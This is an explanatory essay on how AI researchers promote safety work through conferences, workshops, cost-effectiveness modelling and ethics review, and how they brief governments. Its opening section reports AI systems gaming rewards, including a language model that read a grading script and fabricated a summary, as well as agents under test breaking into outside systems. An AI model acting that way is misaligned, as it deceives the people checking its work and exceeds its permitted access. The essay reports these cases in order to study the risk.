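# How AI Researchers Raise Attention to AI Risk, in Their Own Field and in Government

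## Two audiences for warnings about AI risk

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers think the systems their field builds could cause serious harm because nobody can fully understand, predict or control them. They raise this concern with their colleagues through conferences, workshops, surveys and open letters, and with governments by publishing reports, testifying, briefing lawmakers and sometimes taking jobs as advisers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to prepare, traces the concern back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who helped to found computing.

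### What makes a risk technical

Technical AI risk is the risk of serious harm that arises because people cannot reliably understand, predict or control an AI system's behaviour. It differs from harm that depends only on who uses the system. A fraudster who writes scam letters with a chatbot, for example, is misusing a tool that works as designed.

The plainest example of the technical kind comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues trained a program to play it using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Human players know that the point is to finish ahead of the other boats, but the researchers used the game's score as the reward, and players score by hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go together with finishing the race. Instead,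 the boat circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised their makers, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody could have spotted the problem from the scoring rule alone. On a track without a lagoon, the same rule would probably not have led to the circling.

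Having a person judge the result does not fully solve the problem, because the person can be misled. In another experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount, people compared video clips of a robot hand and picked the clip in which the hand came closer to grasping an object. The hand ended up between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from the only angle the judges could see. Once the researchers noticed this, they fixed it by adding visual cues for depth.

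Language models, the systems behind chatbots, show the same pattern. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models a batch of tasks in which one file was empty, and told them that a script would check only whether every task had an answer in roughly the right format. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 opened the script and then made up a summary of an article that did not exist. Every leading model they tested exploited a loophole at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. In four pairs of models compared before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve reasoning, the later version exploited loopholes 32 to 170 percent more often. Telling a model not to use a particular loophole usually helped, but that requires knowing about the loophole beforehand. The models date from 2025 and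 some of the settings were artificial, so the exact rates are a poor guide to newer systems. The problem has persisted, though, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) ranks loophole-finding among the leading concerns of people who design tests for AI.

Alignment is the research problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Bengio and colleagues distinguish two ways it can fail. In goal misspecification, the developers reward the wrong thing, as with the boat. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right but the system learns the wrong goal from it. For example, researchers trained a program to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and went to the old place.

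The boat was harmless because anyone could switch the program off. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Definitions vary. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists some that refer to losing control, others to losing oversight and others to systems that actively undermine control, and argues that such definitions leave "control" itself undefined. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Loss of control would require a system able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives it the access to do so. Experts disagree about all three conditions. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In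 February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities but fell well short of what loss of control would require. They made that judgement before a series of incidents that summer in which AI agents under test broke into outside computer systems.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, but even a single campaign can define it in two ways. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public call against a rush to build such systems, describes AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute's press release for the same campaign, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, puts the threshold at "most" cognitive tasks. A lawmaker writing a prohibition would have to choose between the two, because developers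 could reach "most" well before "essentially all".

### A field that runs on conferences

In machine learning, the branch of AI behind current systems, researchers publish their main work as conference papers, whereas in most sciences a conference talk is a preview of a journal article. They submit full papers by a fixed deadline, other researchers review them over the following months, and the accepted papers become the permanent record. Four conferences come up repeatedly: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning), ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) and the annual conference of AAAI (the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence), which covers AI more broadly.

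Speed is probably a large part of the explanation. In *Position*, a critique of the conference system, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) write that the life cycle of AI research is often under seven months, and that even conference papers are commonly out of date by the time their authors present them. Papers would be even more out of date if a journal took a year to review them.

Acceptance also works as a credential. Chen and colleagues describe it as a sign that the community has recognised the work, and employers can count acceptances far more quickly than they can read papers. By 2024 the average faculty member in AI was publishing over 4.5 papers a year, about double the rate a decade earlier and more than twice the rate in other areas of computer science. Chen and colleagues think doctoral students face the most pressure. Their evidence on morale is weak, since it comes from 405 discussion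 threads on Reddit, where unhappy people may well post more. The publication counts are much more reliable, and they show a field in which a young researcher can't take on many projects that reviewers will reject.

Reviewers are also overstretched. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) cites the ICML organisers' figure of 24,371 submissions for 2026. Yang, Wei and Pei (2025), in *Paper Copilot*, blame rapid growth for heavy workloads, superficial reviews and papers assigned to reviewers without the right expertise. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) describes a 2021 test in which the NeurIPS organisers found that a paper's acceptance depended heavily on which reviewers it was assigned. Authors writing on unfamiliar subjects are most at risk from this inconsistency.

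This is why people who want more safety research (work on aligning, interpreting, testing or securing capable AI systems) closely follow how conferences operate. The organisers decide which topics appear in the call for papers, who reviews submissions, which workshops to host and which papers win prizes. These decisions can make studying loss of control over AI a safer or riskier choice for someone who needs a job in two years, though organisers cannot order anyone to study it.

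### Who decides in a legislature

Lawmakers have quite different incentives, and authority among them is more scattered. In the United States Congress, few members study any given bill in detail before voting. They rely on staffers, who work for a member or a committee and research issues, meet outsiders and advise on positions. A staffer may cover AI alongside several unrelated subjects. Committees, each responsible for certain subjects, hold hearings, amend bills and decide which ones to send on. Most bills never get past this stage. Party leaders then choose which of the remaining bills come to a vote, and AI bills compete with everything else for time. Both chambers must pass the same text, and the president can veto it. In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, the government controls most of the timetable, so ministers and civil servants matter more and individual members less.

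Besides the legislature, government includes executive agencies, which turn statutes into detailed rules, enforce them, and sometimes employ their own technical specialists. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation do technical work on advanced AI from inside government. An agency can often act faster than a legislature, but only within the powers and budget lawmakers have given it.

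In July 2023, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee invited Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, with over 40 years in the field, to testify. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* first explains what AI is and how it works, then covers present harms, including biased decisions, manipulation on social media, deepfakes and lost jobs, and only then turns to the problem of control. Russell doubted that more data and computing power alone would produce AI that matches people across the board, and he thought several breakthroughs were still missing. He argued for acting despite this uncertainty by pointing to September 1933, when the physicist Lord Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" and Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction the next day. Russell asked for basic safety requirements and for the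 removal from the market of systems that violated them.

The senators on the subcommittee could put this on the record, question him and draft a bill, but they could not make the rest of Congress consider it. Someone who wants a law therefore has to persuade several groups in turn, each with different reasons to say no.

### Two questions and the main answers

The first question is whether researchers should use their venues and standing to promote safety work at all. One objection is that a conference belongs to people who broadly agree about methods but disagree, often sharply, about dangers. Supporters can reply that organisers already steer research when they pick topics and prizes, so leaving safety out is also a choice. The second question is how to get people without technical training to act on a technical risk. A senator cannot check a claim about reinforcement learning and has to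 decide whom to believe, usually before the evidence is conclusive. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma, in which governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

The two audiences are connected because governments ask experts what they think. Bengio's panel exists because governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park wanted a shared scientific account, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to it. But experts know most about what they have studied, which depends partly on what their field rewards. The panel lists detailed work on how loss of control might happen among the gaps in research. If conferences give researchers little reason to do that work, the evidence will stay limited, which gives lawmakers a reason to wait.

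If advocates recruit people into safety research because those people are already worried about AI, a growing number of worried specialists is weaker evidence of danger than it seems. The specialists may still be right, so lawmakers should give more weight to their arguments and evidence than to their number.

People who have thought about these questions give six main answers:

- Build the research field first, so that trained people and solid results exist when governments come asking.
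- Keep scientific venues out of advocacy, because outsiders trust a conference only as long as it judges papers on their quality.
- Put present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy first, since people are already suffering them.
- Seek formal consensus, so that governments get a weighed account of the whole field instead of the views of whichever expert they happened to call.
- Warn lawmakers directly, without waiting for the field to agree.
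- Build expertise inside government, so that officials can judge technical claims for themselves.

Some of these approaches are compatible. A researcher can testify as an individual while her conference stays neutral, and Russell dealt with present harms and the control problem in the same testimony. Other approaches conflict. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, which helps a panel with nominees from so many governments stay united, whereas Russell could ask for specific rules because he spoke only for himself. There is also conflict over scope. The 2025 edition of the international report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition leaves them out to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, and its writers point to a United Nations panel for the broader concerns. Someone who puts present harms first could fairly object to that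 division.

The field-building answer has the most organised support. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, estimates in its guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* that a few dozen people worked full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. Safety papers also now appear regularly at the main conferences. It is less clear how much of this the recruiters caused. In a survey by the funder Coefficient Giving, over 60 percent of several hundred people in the field said a specific field-building project had been among the most important influences on their path. But the survey reached only people who had stayed in the field, and 80,000 Hours does this kind of recruiting itself. 80,000 Hours also reports that some critics think the field has done more harm than good so far, by advertising AI's economic potential or by tying safety to liberal politics.

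Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that 80,000 Hours cites, estimate that fellowships will train around 2,000 AI safety researchers in 2026 and only around 300 people for all other kinds of work. On those figures, far more new entrants are preparing to address other researchers than legislators.

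## Workshops, socials and prizes at research conferences

People who want to interest AI researchers in safety usually go where those researchers already meet. The large machine learning conferences host dozens of workshops (small themed meetings with their own papers and lighter review than the main programme). They also host socials (informal gatherings around a shared interest) and competitions with prizes. These events cost little compared with hiring a researcher, and the organisers hope that some participants will change what they study.

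### How a workshop could change what people study

Several months before a conference, groups of researchers send it workshop proposals, each with a topic and a list of speakers, and the conference chooses which workshops to host. The chosen organisers then publish a call for papers that lists the subjects they want. Someone who has never worked on safety can see from this list which problems people in the area care about.

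Workshop papers are usually short, and reviewers hold them to a lower standard than papers in the main programme. Most workshops let authors submit the same work to a main conference later. A doctoral student can therefore spend a few weeks on an unfamiliar subject without giving up the chance to publish the work there. Workshop organisers also choose the reviewers, so a paper on an unusual topic is more likely to reach somebody who understands it.

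The day consists of talks, posters and a lot of conversation. The conversation is probably the most valuable part, since people can watch the talks later. A student might meet a future co-author or hear that a laboratory is hiring. The organisers hope she will write more papers on the subject and eventually take a job in it.

A workshop meant to draw researchers into AI safety can fail at almost any stage. The conference may reject the proposal. If it accepts, the audience may already be convinced, because researchers choosing among many workshops on the same day tend to pick the one closest to their own work. Researchers may submit papers they would have written anyway, with a new introduction about safety. A newcomer may leave enthusiastic but have a supervisor whose grants pay for other work. Some of those who do switch to safety research would have done so without the workshop. If the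 workshop takes place, an organiser who only counts attendees can't tell these outcomes from success.

Competitions require entrants to work on a chosen task, but entrants can drop the subject once the competition closes. People can attend a social without submitting a paper, which makes it easier for the merely curious to come. However, an evening of conversation gives them little reason to change the direction of their research careers.

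### From Asilomar to NeurIPS

One of the first organised discussions of AI risk among leading researchers reached mostly reassuring conclusions. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of AAAI, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI and co-chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the two chairs. After months of discussion by email and phone, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA.

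Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel was sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, and of any large-scale loss of control. The group that discussed these fears suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. Panellists agreed, however, that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. The chairs also contrasted their situation with that of the biologists, who had met during a moratorium on their own experiments. AI researchers in 2009 were more often disappointed by their field's slow progress.

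The mood had changed by January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, then less than a year old, held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Selman gave a talk there on what had happened since Asilomar. In his slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled that the 2009 panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings, which came from outside AI, too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently. He attributed the change mainly to machine perception, which had finally begun to work, so that systems could "see" and "hear", but also to deep learning and to commercial interest on a new scale.

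But Selman saw no consensus on what to do. The biologists had been able to contain their experiments physically and ban some of them. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technology, such as face recognition. He thought it more promising to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or a separate AI module that monitors a system while it runs.

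The organisers designed the meeting for frank discussion among respected people in the field. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), they kept the media out and barred participants from sharing anyone's statements without permission. The scientific committee included Horvitz, Selman, Stuart Russell and the three founders of DeepMind. The programme included sessions on economics and law as well as the intelligence explosion. At least five of the 2009 panellists appear in the group photograph, so some of the same people were discussing the question again with new evidence.

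GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* reports that Elon Musk, who had spoken at the conference, announced a $10 million donation soon afterwards, and that the institute then invited research proposals. Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a further $1,186,000. In July, Tegmark (2015) announced in *And the winners are…* that reviewers had chosen 37 teams from almost 300 proposals to share about $7 million over three years, an average of roughly $190,000 per team. The number of proposals shows that many researchers would work on the subject if someone paid them, but not how many the conference had persuaded, since a researcher who needs a grant has reason to apply whatever she thinks of the danger.

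Researchers still needed problems they could work on with the systems they had. In 2016 Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues supplied some in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Two of the six authors, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, are in the Puerto Rico photograph. The paper avoids speculation about superintelligence and asks how an ordinary cleaning robot might cause accidents, dividing the answer into five problems:

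- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because going through it is the fastest route.
- Reward hacking: a robot rewarded for seeing no mess covers the mess up.
- Scalable oversight: people cannot check every decision, such as whether an object on the floor is rubbish or somebody's phone.
- Safe exploration: the robot should try out new mopping strategies without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
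- Distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests experiments for each problem it describes. To study side effects, a researcher could build a simple simulated world in which a program has to move a block past several vases, then test whether it learns to avoid breaking them without being explicitly told to. A student could run this on modest equipment and write it up as an ordinary machine learning paper, whatever she or her reviewers thought about the long-term danger. In 2017, DeepMind researchers published a set of small simulated worlds for tests of this kind. However, results from such tests may reveal little about a system that is trying to escape human control.

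Five years later, the subject had its own workshop at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, lists the ML (machine learning) Safety Workshop and the Trojan Detection Competition at NeurIPS 2022 among its past projects. A trojan is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in an AI model. CAIS also held a social at NeurIPS. Most of the workshop's budget of about $110,000 went on prizes, some of them for authors who added an appendix analysing how their work bore on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. This was an unusually direct attempt to influence what researchers think about, because authors had to write about the danger to compete for those prizes.

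### Safety meetings in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 there were many more meetings for people who wanted to discuss AI safety. ICML hosted a workshop on technical AI governance that July, and NeurIPS hosted one in December on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, ran its own Alignment Workshops alongside ICLR in Singapore in April and NeurIPS in San Diego in December, so that researchers already in town could attend. Singapore's government also brought together roughly a hundred researchers and officials during the week of ICLR to discuss research priorities. CAIS offered $250,000 in its SafeBench competition for new tests that measure or reduce AI risks.

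AI safety now has dedicated conferences as well. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Russell helped to found, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025 and its second there a year later. Organisers of a dedicated conference don't have to compete for a workshop slot, and they can bring computer scientists and policy people together for several days. But somebody who travels to Paris for a conference on safe AI has almost certainly decided already that the subject matters, whereas a NeurIPS attendee can wander into a safety workshop between two other sessions. Dedicated conferences are therefore probably better for helping existing safety researchers work together than for recruiting new ones. Meetings held beside a big conference fall in between, depending on how many newcomers the organisers admit.

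### A model of what the 2022 events achieved

In 2023 CAIS published an unusually explicit attempt to estimate how much research such events produce. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* covers the Trojan competition, the NeurIPS social and the NeurIPS workshop. It measures research in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of work, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning field. The scientist works at peak productivity, in the present, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of making AI models withstand inputs designed to fool them.

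Other kinds of research count for more or less than one QARY a year. For each participant, the modellers calculate

QARYs = S × A × ∫ L(t) × R(t) × P(t) × D(t) × K(t) dt, with t running from 0 to 60 years.

S is the weight for the person's job and A is their ability. The remaining terms can change over a career: L is the amount of research labour, R is the relevance of the topic, P is productivity relative to the person's peak, D is the discount for work done later, and K is the chance that the person is still in AI. The modellers calculate the event's benefit as the difference between the totals with and without it. They then divide this benefit by the event's cost in millions of dollars to get its cost-effectiveness.

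They start with a simple example in which an event costs $100,000 and reaches 100 scientists. Each scientist has a 1 percent chance of moving from irrelevant work to adversarial robustness for the next 60 years, which adds 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 QARYs on average. The event therefore adds 60 QARYs, or 600 per $1 million.

The full version needs many more assumptions, and these matter most:

- A professor counts as 10 scientists, while an engineer or a doctoral student counts as a tenth of one. After graduation, the average student counts as about two thirds of a scientist.
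- Research on trojans is 10 times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Research on stopping AI systems from seeking power is 100 times as relevant.
- Participants in all three events have average ability.
- Research loses 20 percent of its value for each year that it lies in the future.
- Events shift later research only slightly. In the Trojan competition, 2 percent of the research by scientists, professors and students moves towards trojans, and engineers don't change at all.

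For comparison, the modellers estimated the effect of paying a talented scientist for one year, or a talented doctoral student for five, to work on trojans. They also included two hypothetical events, a prize for work on power-seeking and a cheaper version of the workshop.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Hypothetical prize on power-seeking | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
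| Hypothetical cheaper workshop | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| One scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| One doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

One scientist can produce 84 research years in a single year because the modellers assume this scientist has ten times the average ability and works on a topic ten times as relevant as the reference topic. Multiplying these gives 100, which the other adjustments reduce to 84.

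The events are still more cost-effective because they cost so little per participant. A participant costs about $15 at the social, $200 at the workshop and $300 in the competition, against $500,000 for the scientist. Professors also made up a large share of the audience at the social and the workshop, and the modellers count each professor as ten scientists. But the modellers expect socials to scale much less well than workshops or prizes, because only so many people at a conference might come to another social about AI safety. The social's lead is therefore not a reason to put a million dollars into socials.

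### The cheaper workshop, and what happens if fewer people change topic

The cheaper workshop is identical to the real one except that it offers $75,000 less in prizes. It costs $35,000 and adds 250 QARYs, which is $140 per QARY, compared with about $306 at the real workshop. This equals 7,143 QARYs per $1 million, which the modellers round to 7,000.

Spending another $75,000 on prizes raises the benefit from 250 to 360 QARYs, so the additional 110 QARYs cost about $680 each. If that is right, an organiser with $110,000 would do better to run three cheap workshops at different conferences than one with generous prizes. But the result depends on how many people drop out when the prizes shrink, which the modellers estimated very informally, partly by intuition. They advise scepticism about estimates for any budgets other than the original ones.

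If the workshop shifts people's later research only a tenth as far as the modellers assume, and nothing else changes, its benefit falls in proportion, from 250 QARYs to 25, and its cost-effectiveness falls to about 700 QARYs per $1 million. That is still more cost-effective than paying the scientist, whose grant fixes the research topic without any need for persuasion. If the shift is a hundredth as large as assumed, the workshop adds only 2.5 QARYs, or about 70 per $1 million, and paying the scientist is more cost-effective. The two options are equal when the shift is roughly a fortieth of the assumed size.

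The model's fortyfold advantage for workshops over a scientist's salary is small relative to its uncertainty. The modellers say that two plausible sets of views on which research is relevant, and on how much events change it, could make a programme's final impact differ by a factor of more than 1,000. Some of that variation would also affect the scientist's figure, but the model still can't establish that workshops are a better use of money than salaries. It does show that the answer depends on how many people change topic.

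The discount rate also has a large effect. If each year's research is worth 20 percent less than the year before's, a 60-year career is worth about 4.5 years of present research, so the 60 QARYs in the simple example shrink to about 4.5. For the three real events, discounting and the adjustments for productivity and for people leaving AI together cut the estimates by a factor of about 14. The ranking of the three hardly changes, because all three are meant to influence research that starts right away.

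The modellers justify the 20 percent by arguing that new research areas often grow exponentially at first, so someone who joins a field of three people can influence it far more than someone who joins a field of 300. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2023 because over a thousand people work on AI safety, but it still holds for topics that few of them study. The modellers acknowledge an opposing view that the most useful safety work may require more advanced AI systems to study, which could make later research more valuable than research today.

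### Objections to the model

CAIS commissioned the model and ran the events, and its staff decided which research counts as relevant. Anyone who disagrees with CAIS about what makes AI dangerous will therefore get different results for the same events. Someone who thinks work on power-seeking is speculative, for example, would not give it 100 times the weight of work on adversarial robustness. Self-interest doesn't obviously explain the whole pattern, since CAIS's own Trojan competition scores far below its social. But every one of its events scores higher than simply paying researchers, and an organisation that runs events may be inclined to believe that result.

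A more serious problem is that the model's most important inputs are guesses. To estimate how much each event changed people's research, the modellers asked practitioners who knew the events what participants had worked on before and afterwards, then adjusted the answers for consistency. They admit that most of their assumptions came second-hand "following a short moment of thought" and that this is not a robust method.

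CAIS had published its code, which made it possible for readers to check the model, but those who tried had trouble following it. One reader of the code for the social found that the entire benefit came from a rise of about 25 percent in the average relevance of attendees' research. This seemed to rest on a line that gave about a hundred people the same improvement, with no explanation of where the number came from. The code also divided the total by 400 attendees, although the model predicted about 310. The reader suspected that one of the figures was wrong, and was surprised that a social could add half a research year per person. Another reader asked how the modellers had estimated the number of people who changed direction, but the answer did not make clear to them why the practitioners believed their own figures. A reader of the companion analysis, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs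 for AI safety research*, could not find the assumption of tenfold ability in the code.

The modellers replied to the second reader that guesses about changed minds matter less for comparing events, because the assumed effect on each person's research differs only about twofold between events, while the cost per participant differs about twentyfold. The reader was not satisfied, because the twofold figure is also a guess. If workshops convert a hundred times as many people as socials, the ranking is wrong.

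The modellers call their analysis a starting point that should support decisions without determining them. They warn that it may miss crucial factors, such as how one programme affects another, and they invite people who disagree to publish their own models. These caveats are fair, and they make the estimate of 29,000 QARYs per $1 million too uncertain to quote as a finding about socials.

QARYs also leave out effects on government. They count only research, so if a workshop led a computer scientist to advise a senator, the advice would not be counted. A funder who wants to compare a workshop with a briefing in Congress needs another measure, or at least a way to convert between research and policy influence.

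### What follow-up data would show

The modellers recommend comparing participants' research records before and after an event with those of a control group. Most of the data is public, since researchers publish under their own names. A study could take everyone who submitted to a safety workshop, classify their papers from the three years before and after it, and do the same for similar researchers who submitted to other workshops at the same conference.

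If most participants already worked on safety, the event mainly brought existing safety researchers together, which may be useful but is not recruitment. If participants moved towards safety no faster than the comparison group, their move reflected a trend in the field rather than an effect of the workshop. A lasting difference between the two groups would be much better evidence of an effect, especially if it also appeared between researchers whose papers were narrowly accepted and those whose papers were narrowly rejected, since they probably began with similar interests. Interviews could then help establish whether the talks, the contacts or the prize money made the difference.

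One workshop would probably be too small to show whether attending leads researchers to take up safety work. Suppose that 5 percent of comparable researchers would do so without attending, and that attending raises the figure to 7 percent. A study would need about 2,200 attendees and 2,200 non-attendees for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The CAIS model estimates turnout at the 2022 workshop at about 590, so researchers would have to pool roughly four workshops of that size. Organisers would also have to collect the names of people who attended without submitting a paper, and get permission to follow them up, at the door.

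## Conference rules and tracks on the consequences of research

The rules of a main conference apply to everyone who submits a paper, while a workshop reaches only the researchers who choose to attend. Conference organisers can require authors to write about the consequences of their work, and can let reviewers flag a paper for ethics review, in which other specialists comment on possible harms. They can also dedicate a track, or part of the conference, to a subject such as alignment. Organisers set the criteria that reviewers use to score papers, including whether the consequences of the work affect the score.

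The drawback of a requirement is that an uninterested author can comply in one sentence and go back to the experiments.

### The NeurIPS statement of 2020

In 2020 NeurIPS required every submission to include a broader-impact statement, a section on the possible good and bad consequences of the work for society. The statement did not count towards the page limit. The organisers also began sending some papers to ethics reviewers, although nobody had yet published criteria for what counted as an ethical problem, as NeurIPS (2021) acknowledged in its later ethics guidelines.

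*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all the NeurIPS 2020 papers. Authors tended to discuss benefits more than harms, since those who want a paper accepted have little reason to dwell on the damage it could do. Many wrote about the same established topics, such as privacy, fairness, robustness and safety. Ashurst and colleagues thought one year was too short to judge the requirement, because authors had only light guidance and few examples to follow.

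The text of a statement also can't show whether writing it changed anyone's mind. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) addressed this more directly by asking researchers what they thought of the requirement, how they had found drafting a statement, and how they looked back on it once they knew which papers had been accepted. The conference also surveyed authors. From this and other consultations, the 2021 programme chairs concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it.

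The chairs therefore replaced the statement with a checklist. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explain in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that they built it into the document template so that authors would see the questions while writing. Most of the questions concern openness, such as "Did you describe the limitations of your work?" Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and a "no" is not a reason for rejection. Authors could now discuss negative impacts anywhere in the paper, but the discussion had to fit within the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine. The chairs also told reviewers to reward authors for being open about possible harms.

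Ethics review continued alongside the checklist. Ethics reviewers could comment on a flagged paper but not reject it; the chairs reserved that power for extreme cases. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) reports that ethics review led to several conditional acceptances and one rejection in 2021.

### What NeurIPS and ICML require in 2026

The two conferences now have different rules. The 2026 NeurIPS handbook still requires the checklist but not a section on broader impacts (NeurIPS, 2026). Authors should consider negative impacts, and any discussion of them must fit within the nine pages allowed. ICML requires a separate impact statement, which does not count towards the page limit. However, where the consequences are already well established, ICML lets authors copy a stock sentence stating that the work aims to advance machine learning and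 has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

ICML does give authors a reason to think before they copy the sentence, because ethics reviewers will see it if someone later flags the paper. Reviewers of ordinary papers also say whether the authors have addressed the societal impact of their work, according to the review form reprinted in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026).

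Neither conference aims its rules mainly at technical AI risk. The NeurIPS code of ethics covers the treatment of research participants and data, and lists safety, security, discrimination, surveillance, deception, the environment, human rights and bias. Under the code, authors should consider whether a technology's direct use, side effects or misuse could harm people. NeurIPS refuses research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. The code does not list loss of control, though an author could discuss it under side effects.

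Statements about individual papers also suit some dangers better than others. If a dataset exposes people's medical records, its makers can see the problem and fix it. But concern about loss of control is often about general progress, to which thousands of papers each contribute a little. A researcher who makes training slightly faster can truthfully write that the work advances machine learning and that nothing needs highlighting.

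### What authors do after an ethics flag

Nishi and colleagues tested whether ethics review changes research even after reviewers have lost their influence over it. They used ICLR because it publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. Among 47,893 submissions, they found 2,498 that reviewers had flagged on ethical grounds. The yearly number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers searched for later public versions of these, checked each possible match by hand, and kept 446 resubmissions.

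For each paper, they checked whether the part of the work that the reviewer had objected to had changed. They saw no relevant change in 217 papers. In another 153, the authors had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a paragraph on limitations. In only 76 papers, or 17 percent, had the authors changed their methods or procedures. Some had removed information that identified people, and others had added safety evaluations or obtained participants' consent.

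The review histories suggest a reason. Authors can reply to the first reviews while reviewers can still raise their scores, and in these replies they often conceded part of an ethical objection. Many of these concessions were missing from the next version of the paper. In most of the 25 histories that Nishi and colleagues read in full, only one of three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so an author could reasonably hope that the next reviewers would not mention it. One author they interviewed compared peer review to a "coin flip". Only three of the 25 authors they invited agreed to talk, so the interviews offer possible explanations but don't show what authors in general think.

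The 17 percent could underestimate the effect of flags. Nishi and colleagues could not count authors who abandoned a project because of a flag, and they did not follow the roughly 640 flagged papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors had the strongest reason to do what reviewers wanted. The figure could also be an overestimate, because projects change between submissions anyway. Without a comparison group of similar unflagged papers, we can't tell how many of the 76 would have changed regardless.

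To make concerns harder to drop, Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit, so that an independent ethics reviewer can look at the problem again. They would also like conferences to review ethics before authors collect their data. Both proposals need more reviewers. NeurIPS (2026) staffs its ethics review with volunteers, who take up to five papers each. At that rate, a conference with as many flagged papers as ICLR 2026 would need 220 volunteers to give each one a single ethics review.

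### Do the rules produce only boilerplate?

Critics of these requirements argue that they produce standard phrases instead of thought. ICML's stock sentence is an obvious example, since the organisers wrote it themselves. ICLR has a related rule that authors disclose how they used AI in preparing a paper, and *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) reports that 95 submissions to the 2026 conference contained exactly the same disclosure. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) finds that researchers often write ethics statements without engaging with the ethics of their own work, and adds that the long NeurIPS checklist encourages them to see ethics as bureaucracy.

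But when the statement is optional, many authors leave it out, as the same review of music papers found. The review recommends that audio conferences require one. A requirement does get people to write something. ACL and EMNLP, two conferences on language processing, began requiring a section on limitations in 2022, and *What Limits Us?* (2026) found that only 95 accepted papers, or 0.6 percent, lacked one over the following years. About half of those discussed their limitations elsewhere.

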